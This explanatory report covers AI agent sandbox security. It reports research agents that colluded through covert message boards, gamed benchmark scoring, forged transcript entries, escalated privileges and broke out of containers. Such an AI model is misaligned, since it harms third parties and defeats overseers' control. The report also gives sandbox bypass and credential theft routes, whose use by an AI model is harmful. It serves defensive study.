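Penligent, a security vendor, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let code in the agent's local sandbox connect to hosts outside the user's allowlist. The researcher Aonan Guan found the flaw, which affected releases 2.0.24 to 2.1.89 and lasted about five and a half months. It affected the sandbox on a developer's own computer, not the one Anthropic hosts for its code execution tool.

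Tuttle mentions another mistake, in which software treats an empty allowlist as permission to connect anywhere. Someone who removes the last entry would reasonably expect that to block all connections.

A customer can check for that mistake by trying to connect to a site that is not on the list, but this test might miss an open DNS route. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the connection appeared to fail, and McQuade had to watch the server at the other end to learn that the DNS lookup had left the sandbox.

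### How a cloud role gives code access to outside data

Code in a sandbox can also harm outside data without sending it anywhere, if the code has permission to read, change or delete that data. On a cloud service, this permission often comes from a role, which is a set of permissions (such as the right to read files in one storage area) that a customer assigns to a machine or service.

The cloud company issues temporary credentials for the role. Programs on the machine collect them from a metadata service, an internal address that supplies information about the machine. This improves security because developers don't have to write permanent passwords into their code.

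But the metadata service supplies the credentials to any program on the machine. If the bookkeeper's firm gives its interpreter a role that can read payroll storage, a script that averages salaries can read that storage, and so can a script the model writes because of a prompt injection. Malicious code in a library could read it too, and BeyondTrust counts more than 270 third-party packages in AWS's interpreter.

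Code can use the role from inside the sandbox, where the network mode limits which services it can reach. The code can also send the credentials to someone outside, who can use them from a computer that the network mode doesn't restrict.

Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* (2025) demonstrates this kind of theft. Sood ran code in Sandbox mode, obtained the role's credentials and used them outside the sandbox to contact an AWS service that the sandbox could not reach. An AWS filter rejected code containing certain text associated with the metadata service, but Sood easily bypassed it.

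The attacker in Sood's scenario already had permission to run code in the interpreter. An employee with few permissions of their own could use that access to gain all of the role's permissions. AWS's logs would then attribute the employee's actions to the interpreter, and by default they did not record who had run code there, so misuse would be hard to trace.

AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles. It also published a guidance page that explains the risk.

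This position is defensible, since AWS's ordinary rented servers work in much the same way. But the customer usually chooses the software on those servers, whereas a hosted interpreter runs programs that a model has just written and nobody has checked.

### What Unit 42 found in the metadata service

Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service accepted an older type of request that did not require a session token, a temporary pass that a program must obtain before it can ask for credentials. Requiring a token helps against an attacker who can trick a program into opening a web address but cannot run code on the machine.

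Requiring a token makes little difference in Code Interpreter, as Unit 42 acknowledges, because malicious code there can obtain one. The lack of this requirement was more serious in AgentCore Runtime, the AWS service that runs whole agents, because an ordinary flaw in an agent's web software might have been enough to expose the credentials.

AWS responded by requiring tokens for newly deployed agents from February 14, 2026. It also let customers turn off the older type of request on existing agents. Code Interpreter could still accept both types in accounts that had used AgentCore before that date.

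The metadata service also supplied a link for uploading files to AWS-owned storage. This link first led Unit 42 to suspect that Sandbox mode was not fully isolated, because a machine needs some network access to upload files to S3. AWS said its own software used the link to store logs and that the link worked only for that purpose. Unit 42 likewise found that it could not write files to arbitrary locations.

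Unit 42 then combined its findings into one attack, in which code collected the role's credentials and sent them out through DNS. AWS has closed the DNS route in Sandbox mode. Gebala thought that credentials might also be sent out through S3 but did not test this, and assumed that the role would need permission to write to the attacker's storage. Sood's work on public storage suggests that the role may not need that permission.

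### Limiting what a role can do

The damage from a stolen role depends on its permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every S3 file in a customer's account. It also had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and Secrets Manager, where AWS customers store passwords and keys. Several published code examples used the same role. With such a role, a prompt injection in one supplier's spreadsheet could expose these files, databases, passwords and keys as well as the salaries.

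An interpreter can be given too broad a role by accident, because several parts of AgentCore can use the same role. For example, a developer might give an interpreter that only calculates averages the role that another component uses to read secrets. Unit 42 adds that the word "sandbox" encourages customers to attach powerful roles that they would never give to an interpreter with open outbound network access.

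A customer can often avoid the risk by not giving the interpreter a role. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* reports that AWS's built-in interpreter has no credentials configured. The role is optional for interpreters that customers create, and an interpreter without one has no credentials to steal, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*. The bookkeeper's application could fetch the spreadsheet itself and pass only that file to the interpreter.

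This is not possible with AgentCore Runtime, which always requires a role. BeyondTrust found that a single AWS permission let its holder run commands as root inside an agent's microVM and read the role's credentials. The commands bypassed the agent and its model, so the model could not refuse them. AWS recommends giving this permission only to people who need to run commands directly, but one of its ready-made access policies includes it.

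If an interpreter needs regular access to other AWS services, Sonrai Security recommends putting the permitted operations in a separate function the agent can call. For example, the function could return one department's salaries but offer no way to list the firm's other files. The agent could still misuse the function, but only to perform operations the function's developer had included.

### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

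Some providers keep keys and passwords out of the sandbox even when the code needs to use a protected service. The code sends its request without the key, and a program on the host checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request.

Vercel's firewall works this way, according to Tuttle. For destinations the customer selects, it decrypts the request, adds the key and encrypts the request again before sending it on. It passes other permitted connections through without decrypting them. The customer can restrict the key to particular kinds of request, so a script could submit a payroll report but not download employee records from the same service.

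Developers often put keys in environment variables, which are settings a program can read while it runs. Code that the agent generates can read them too. In its agent sandboxes, OpenAI offers a vault that keeps the real values outside the sandbox.

Code in the sandbox cannot steal a key that stays outside it, but during the session the code can still make any request to which the host adds the key. A prompt injection could use such a request to submit a false payroll report, so Tuttle recommends limiting a key's permissions even when the sandbox never receives it.

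The host program also has to send the key to the right place. In Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in virtual machines on a developer's computer, it sometimes failed to do so. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published on November 30, 2026, describes how a malicious kit (a packaged agent configuration, which may come from a third party) could obtain a developer's real keys for services such as Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

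When a developer approved a kit's use of a key, Docker recorded the approved destinations. But it did not check that record when it later sent the key, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). It checked only that the developer had approved a key for that service, then sent the key to whatever destinations the current version of the kit specified. A kit's author could therefore publish a harmless version, wait for approval and redirect the key in an update.

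Peyton Kennedy, the Endor Labs researcher who found the flaw, confirmed it with a dummy key and a test server. Docker did not ask for approval again after the update, and the original approval remained in force even after Kennedy deleted the sandbox. The log recorded the permitted connection but not that Docker had added a key to it. A new sandbox would not have helped, because Docker stored both the key and the approval on the host.

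Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on the day Endor Labs published its account. The Hacker News reported no known attacks. Docker rated the severity 5.6 out of 10, and Kennedy rated it 6.9. They disagreed about whether the score should include harm to the account the stolen key unlocks.

Docker makes stored keys available to all of a developer's sandboxes by default, so a malicious kit in one sandbox could expose a key that the developer uses in every other. According to Kennedy, a stolen GitHub key would typically let the thief change the developer's code.

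## How separate runs at OpenAI came to share a message board and reach the internet

In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's internal research environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had removed some safeguards to measure it fully. The incident did not involve ChatGPT's sandbox or OpenAI's other customer products, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

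The agents reached the internet through a server that supplied software packages to their sandboxes. They had already turned the same server into a message board, which connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate.

OpenAI gave the fullest account in a technical report on August 26, 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the agents' behavior in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. OpenAI limited the review to events from June 26 through July 13, and the reviewers did not check OpenAI's own report, so the accounts of what happened in May and on July 19 depend mainly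 on OpenAI.

### One package server for many runs

Each run had its own container, where an agent could use a command line, Python and sometimes a browser. OpenAI controlled the network separately. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a service called WebCache, which applied central restrictions.

Many tasks required extra software. OpenAI did not want containers to contact public package sites, so the containers requested packages from Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. Artifactory downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies for later requests. OpenAI ran its own installation and gave the agents shared credentials for it.

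This reduced direct contact with the internet, but it connected one server to both the internet and many sandboxes. The server also kept files after the runs that wrote them had ended. Anything an agent could write there became cross-session state, which other sessions could read or be affected by. METR notes that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another. That is suitable for programmers who want to share packages, but not for runs that are supposed to be isolated from each other.

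The same problem could arise outside a research lab. If two bookkeeping firms' sandboxes installed libraries through the same writable server, a script at one firm could save the firm's salary file there, where the other firm's script could read it, even if the sandboxes ran on different hosts.

### From a missing file to a message board

Agents had written at least one file to Artifactory by April 20, but the notes resulted from two broken tasks in May. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents and failed, but in trying, it wrote a file to the server.

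On May 12, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the server began to find notes like this one and add their own.

The runs did not have to exploit a flaw, because the shared credentials let them write files as well as download packages. The notes would still have passed between runs even if the containers had perfectly isolated each one from its host. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) similarly describes how a leftover upload credential could give agents a shared memory.

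Reports of OpenAI's August talk at Black Hat, a security conference, differ slightly on how the board began. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agent that first learned to write files also left the first note. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says a different agent left it a few days later, which matches OpenAI's technical report.

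Agents used the first notes to ask for missing files. They soon began to exchange ways around their restrictions too, so a discovery in one run could help any other run that found the board.

### Internet access, then administrator control

On May 26, agents got Artifactory to fetch outside content for them, partly by using information from the board. They exploited a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a visitor make a server contact an address the visitor chooses, using the server's own network access. The agents could then get internet content through Artifactory, although their containers still had no direct internet connection.

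Other agents misused WebCache on the same day. They found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to write to Hugging Face, where they set up a relay that could visit other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in.

According to Willison, OpenAI began training another experimental model on June 11, while the board was still open. OpenAI trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. METR estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents in the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

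On June 26, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials. They submitted a forged credential with administrator rights, and the server returned a valid one. The agents created administrator accounts for themselves and installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server. They posted commands, results and credentials on the board for others to use.

### A rebuild that held for two days

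Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found the unauthorized accounts and plug-ins. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one, without the old messages, running early on July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route to administrator rights and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

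The new restrictions worked at first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt server failed. But shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public website, about three hours after the earliest runs in METR's records had started.

A second message board appeared later that day, after OpenAI had taken away the credential behind the first. Agents could no longer write notes in files, but they could create folders in Artifactory's cache, so they put their messages in the folder names. According to METR, this required only the permissions needed to install packages.

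According to METR's transcripts, the main board began with an agent that created test folders while looking for a way to cheat on its task. Over the next seven hours, the agent concluded that the task was impossible and noticed traces of other agents using the same server. It then realized it could ask them for help. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

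JFrog presents the response as an example of fast repair, saying that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". JFrog appears to be counting from the July outage, since agents had gained administrator control on June 26 and internet access a month before that. The patched server also had other flaws. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that the notes for a later Artifactory release credit OpenAI with finding eight.

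### What the agents gained by sharing

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. About 1,200 of them used the main board between July 8 and July 13, and together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

An agent normally loses what it learned in a sandbox when its session ends, but the board let agents pass it on. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and much more time left, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents. Agents split large files into pieces to share them and created mailboxes for replies. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

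An agent working alone could not have run some of the experiments. The agents were trying to find out how the evaluation scored their answers, but scoring started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Several agents therefore left behind programs that would post a report to the message board when something read their answer file. These agents could not benefit from the results, and they risked failing their own tasks if the programs interfered with scoring.

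At OpenAI, a new run could start with the discoveries of hundreds of earlier runs, which weakens Trail of Bits' case for short sessions in fresh environments. The agents also had far more resources than a customer's script would have. JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours.

Through the shared server, one run could have affected the software that other runs executed, as well as the information available to them. On July 9, an agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory's cache to store its own software image under the name of a trusted one. A test environment that requested the trusted image could have received and run the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

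The agents sometimes ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's files. METR says it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to build a working attack. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

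OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to get into the environment that held the original, copied the code and received a reward. Agents had also occasionally used improvised channels to communicate during training. OpenAI believes they were generalizing from exercises with an official collaboration tool. In a training run that contributed to the persistent model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases became much more common.

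Deleting the old messages did not remove what a model had learned in training. OpenAI points out that the agents behind the July board came from a model it trained while the first board was open. That may help explain why the board returned so quickly, although METR's transcripts show an agent working out the idea for itself from what it found on the server.

Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated the secret codes that agents must submit as proof of success. METR believes they could have submitted these codes and earned a perfect score. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and disqualify codes obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version had no such scorer, but the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to fool one.

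METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. METR's explanation has better support because its researchers could examine the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from what the agents did.

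Both explanations involve cheating on a test. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents first gained a base outside OpenAI on July 9, when they took control of a container that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was using to run a cybersecurity test. The customer had left the application open to the internet. Modal said the attack did not compromise its platform or the isolation between its customers.

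On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. When one of the company's production workers (machines or containers that process uploaded data) opened the dataset, the worker returned its own private files, including credentials.

Hundreds of agents then turned to Hugging Face. That afternoon, they ran commands on a worker by exploiting a template injection flaw, in which software treats text in a settings file as code. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

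About 700 agents took part, according to METR. OpenAI found that they had:

- run code on 41 production workers
- gained root access to at least one of the underlying machines
- downloaded four private code repositories
- proposed a change to private source code, which Hugging Face never adopted

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between July 9 and July 13, according to the company timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

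Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack code. The staff instead ran a downloadable model on their own machines.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' remaining access on July 13. Activity had already fallen sharply because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same time early on July 12. METR could not determine why they stopped. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

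### The keys left in the cache

The agents took over Artifactory again on July 13. They exploited a flaw in how it handled a type of software package and copied the key it used to sign administrator credentials, which let them forge credentials the server would accept.

On July 19, agents running a different internal model found the signing key in Artifactory's cache during a separate evaluation. Earlier agents had left the key, the material needed to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials in an area that anyone with access to the server could read without logging in. The new agents used all three to make themselves administrators. Their model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

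Ending the earlier agents' sessions did not remove the access they had gained, so new agents could use it even if the earlier ones had left no program running. To remove that access, OpenAI would have had to find the copied key material and replace the key on the server.

That day, agents also used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of an Artifactory container inside OpenAI, took control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets. They created public entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face compromise, but it did trigger the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

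### Detection and containment

OpenAI's security monitoring raised that alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had solved one of its assigned challenges.

OpenAI still had to connect this activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, neither company knew which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI wrote again about credentials its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and both companies had seen the agents use the same account on an outside storage service.

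In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of containers, all of which agents had created.

OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access and required every run in the research environment to use a microVM. It blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it from the environment. It also began rebuilding the compromised cluster, with stronger isolation and monitoring planned for the longer term.

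Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had shut down all runs of models in the persistent model's family, but on July 29 it found and stopped another version.

OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its role publicly on July 21. A week later, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. They had used one account as a relay and another to store data.

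### What each safeguard was meant to do

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate container for each run | Keep agents' work apart | The runs shared a server where agents could leave messages |
| No direct internet access | Keep agents away from outside sites | Artifactory had internet access and could fetch content for them |
| Shared Artifactory credentials | Let agents install packages | They also let agents write files, and a flaw turned them into administrator credentials |
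| WebCache | Allow web access under central control | Agents could write to an outside site and build a relay there |
| Outbound network controls | Block connections to the internet | They blocked an agent on July 9, but it went through Artifactory instead |
| The July rebuild | Remove the agents' access and messages | Artifactory had other flaws, and agents could still create folders |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to suspicious activity | Staff let the runs continue after one alert and resumed evaluations after another |
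| Production safeguards on the models | Block or discourage attacks | OpenAI had left them off for the evaluations |

Most of these failures involved Artifactory. OpenAI had several safeguards, but one server provided a way around many of them at once. A stronger boundary around each container would not have stopped the first message board, which used only requests the server allowed.

The boundary around the containers also failed. On July 9, two agents independently gained root access to the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. Agents later learned to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so a transcript could show a different command from the one that had run.

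METR found false entries of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The entries were small tests, and METR saw no agent use the method on a large scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers. At the least, operators should not rely only on records from a system the agent might be able to change.

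OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it gave models the instructions and software it uses for Codex, its coding agent. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level in the research setup. METR did not assess the safeguards but thought OpenAI's filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. These findings are a good reason not to assume that customers' agents would behave the same way, but they are less reassuring about research environments, where companies turn such safeguards off to see what a model can do.

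### The warnings that did not stop the runs

An internal OpenAI team noticed parts of this activity around May 26, well before July 19. It saw an agent using the message board and other cases of prohibited internet access. The board remained open, and OpenAI began training the persistent model about two weeks later.

On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognized that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice. It may be that staff expect suspicious activity from a test of hacking ability, which makes it harder to tell when an agent has gone beyond the test.

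The July outage gave OpenAI another chance to deal with the message board. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and they fixed the flaw that allowed it. But the leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though responders had identified it a week earlier. The evaluations resumed two days after the investigation began.

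By July 20, the part of the cache that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. METR estimated that fewer than 5% of the non-message entries looked like normal use of a package server. Someone checking what the server stored, as well as who connected to it, might have noticed the problem much sooner.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals. At the time, it monitored models' written reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, not in research runs. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. However, the June 27 alert reached people who could have recommended stopping the run, and they decided against it. METR's review did not cover how OpenAI handled the warnings, so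 the only public account of those decisions is OpenAI's own.

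## Tests of whether models can break out of containers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a known kernel flaw to break out of a container. Researchers cannot learn from one incident how often a model would succeed, so they tell a model to escape and count its successes. SandboxEscapeBench, the first benchmark devoted to container escapes, came out in March 2026. Marchand and colleagues built it at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

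In 2024, during a hacking exercise, OpenAI's model o1 scanned the network and found that the testers had mistakenly left Docker's control interface exposed on the machine running the exercise. It used the interface to start new containers and read protected files, so it did not need to attack the container's software. OpenAI described the incident in its safety report on the model.

### A container inside a virtual machine

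A model that passes an escape test would otherwise end up on the tester's own machine. To prevent this, Marchand and colleagues put each container inside a virtual machine and treated the virtual machine as the host. A model that breaks out of its container is still inside the virtual machine, isolated from the computer running the test.

The test software writes a short secret text, called a flag, to a file outside the container. To prove that it has escaped, the model has to read the file and submit the exact text. Some models falsely claimed success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of the failed attempts that the researchers checked, and it submitted 94 wrong answers in one attempt.

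The model can run commands in the container and submit answers. It has no search tool, although the container can reach the internet. The model is told that it is inside a container and must get to the host, and that it is helping a security company that permits whatever the challenge requires. It is not told which weakness the container has.

Each of the 18 tasks has a different planted weakness. Four tasks concern the orchestration software, including one where the container has an account with too many permissions. Eight concern the engine and runtime that start containers, with weaknesses that include Docker's "privileged" mode and Leaky Vessels, the runc flaw from 2024. The other six concern the host's kernel, and several use an old version of Linux with a known flaw.

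A security expert rated the difficulty of the 18 tasks from 1 to 5, based on how long someone experienced with container escapes would need. Two more experts then rated them independently. Each pair of experts agreed on only 9 to 11 tasks, but their ratings never differed by more than two levels.

### The first results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, giving each five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. The table shows successes out of completed attempts for the two best of these models and for Claude Mythos Preview, which the researchers tested later with a much higher token limit.

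| Level | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 15 of 15 | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 34 | 14 of 34 | 30 of 35 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0 of 15 | 2 of 14 | 13 of 15 |

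Marchand and colleagues report an overall success rate for GPT-5 of 0.50 in their main text and 0.49 in their full results. They report a rate of 0.40 for both leading models at level 3 and no successes at levels 4 and 5, but the full results include two level 5 successes by Opus 4.5. Both were on a task where Opus 4.5 had found an unintended route, which may be why the main text omits them.

Opus 4.5 also has two overall scores, 0.49 and 56%, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The first appears to be the share of planned attempts in which it escaped (44 of 90), and the second appears to be the share of tasks it solved at least once (10 of 18). The full results give a third score, 0.52, because only 84 of its attempts counted as complete.

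Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.18, and the downloadable models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 0.16. They exploited some of the simplest configuration mistakes but never succeeded above level 2.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens spent, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This trend is an average across many tasks, and individual tasks can differ from it. On some tasks, the model needed a minimum amount of work before it could succeed at all, so a failure after 100,000 tokens does not show that the model would be unable to exploit the flaw with more tokens.

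Many attempts cost about $1 each, so an attacker can afford to repeat them. A model with a 20% chance of escaping on each attempt would have an 89% chance of escaping at least once in ten independent attempts.

The researchers also tried telling the models which flaw the container had. This hint greatly sped up both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 for up to about 100,000 tokens, which suggests that finding the flaw was the slow part at first. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

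GPT-5.2 scored only 0.27, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training might have weakened its skills as an agent, but there is a more direct explanation in their transcripts. GPT-5.2 gave up before using all its tokens in 92% of its failures, and it used refusal language in about 46% of its attempts, typically asking for authorization. A low score can reflect reluctance as well as inability. That reluctance is not a reliable safeguard, because models that refused partway through often carried on and solved the task.

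### Four routes the researchers did not plan

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that models had reached the hidden file by four unintended routes. Two of these used default login credentials from the software that created the virtual machine. One model guessed a default password, and another reproduced a public default key from memory. Each could then log in to the virtual machine over the network without attacking the container's software.

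In the other two routes, the models exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the researchers had planted. The old Linux versions in these tasks contained several flaws, and the models chose an easier one. Opus 4.5 once did this even though the researchers had left a ready-made attack on the planted flaw available to it.

The researchers closed all four routes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, cites one such discovery to illustrate how easily gaps appear in container setups, even those designed by security-conscious teams. The two login routes resemble o1's escape in 2024. In all three cases, the model could contact the machine outside its container over the network, and a mistake on that machine let the model in.

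A model can learn a good deal about its surroundings before it escapes. In a separate test, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside connections were to internal servers providing access to language models. Researchers told it to find out what it could. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Its clues included domain names in network settings and security certificates. The agent did not escape, but one looking for a way out could use such details to choose its next target.

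### Claude Mythos Preview solves every task

Within two months of releasing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues updated their paper with results for several newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, solved every task at least once. It escaped in 76 of 90 attempts, a score of 0.84. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.68, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.66 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.64.

None of the nine original models solved the Leaky Vessels task. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Opus 4.6 each later solved it on all five attempts, and GPT-5.5 solved it on four.

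The comparison favors the newer models because they could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. The higher limit probably explains some of the improvement, but it cannot explain all of it, because Mythos Preview also did much better than the other three models that had the same limit.

Mythos Preview's reported score is 100%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.5. Both figures appear to be the share of tasks solved at least once. The share of attempts that succeeded was 84% for Mythos Preview and 49% for Opus 4.5.

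In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox had stopped responding. Marchand and colleagues attribute such crashes to the models' own attacks. Kernel attacks typically froze the whole virtual machine, while runtime attacks typically broke only the container. The other three models crashed the sandbox in 47% to 65% of their failures. The researchers count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more.

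That is a reasonable way to score an escape, but it leaves the limit of Mythos Preview's ability unknown, because the model never failed while its sandbox still worked.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the two level 4 tasks, which no other model solved, and in 13 of 15 attempts at level 5. Half of the 14 crashes came on the level 4 tasks. The ratings estimate how long a human expert would need, and they poorly predicted which of the hardest tasks a model could solve.

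### Planted flaws and no monitoring

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench had a planted weakness, and the researchers had a working attack for each one. The results measure how well a model can find and use an existing weakness, but not how often real containers have one. Mythos Preview's perfect record therefore does not mean that it can escape from every container.

The conditions also helped the models in other ways. They were told to escape, nobody was monitoring them, and they did not have to hide what they were doing. But they had only a simple harness, with no search tool or lasting memory, and Marchand and colleagues expect that a more sophisticated setup might raise the scores.

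The benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor, leaks through the processor and attempts to persuade a human operator. The virtual machine was a safety measure and not part of the challenge, so the results apply most directly to tools that rely only on ordinary Docker containers.

According to AISI's summary of the first results, every successful breakout exploited a publicly known weakness, so careful configuration and timely software updates would have stopped them. Marchand and colleagues still recommend treating plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite earlier NCSC guidance that the minimum should be a container inside a hypervisor boundary. Their own experience supports this advice, because even as specialists building a container security benchmark, they left default passwords in place.

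AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. That set is now more useful for tracking progress because a model has solved all the public ones.

### Kernel flaws with standard defenses

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, includes a harder test of the kernel boundary. Of its 898 tasks, 193 are based on real flaws in the Linux kernel. In these tasks, the agent controls a restricted process inside a virtual machine and must take over that machine's kernel to read a secret. It receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build a working attack.

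The researchers first turned off two standard defenses. One loads the kernel at a random place in memory so that an attacker cannot predict useful addresses. The other stops ordinary programs from using user namespaces, which would expose more of the kernel to them. With both off, GPT-5.5 solved 22 tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with the defenses on, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 8 and Mythos Preview on 3.

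Mythos Preview solved all six kernel tasks in SandboxEscapeBench but only 6% of those in ExploitGym, even without the defenses. SandboxEscapeBench uses well-known flaws with published attacks, and it let the model do much more work per attempt. Some ExploitGym flaws may be impossible to exploit. ExploitGym probably better predicts how a model would do against a newly disclosed kernel flaw that has no published attack yet.

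The ExploitGym scores also leave out some successful attacks, because an agent gets credit only for using the assigned flaw. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret 210 times but received credit for only 120. Agents that used a different flaw had usually found a more useful one near the assigned flaw. In rarer cases, they rejected the assigned flaw as useless and searched for an entirely new way in. If an operator fixes one known flaw, a model may therefore exploit another.

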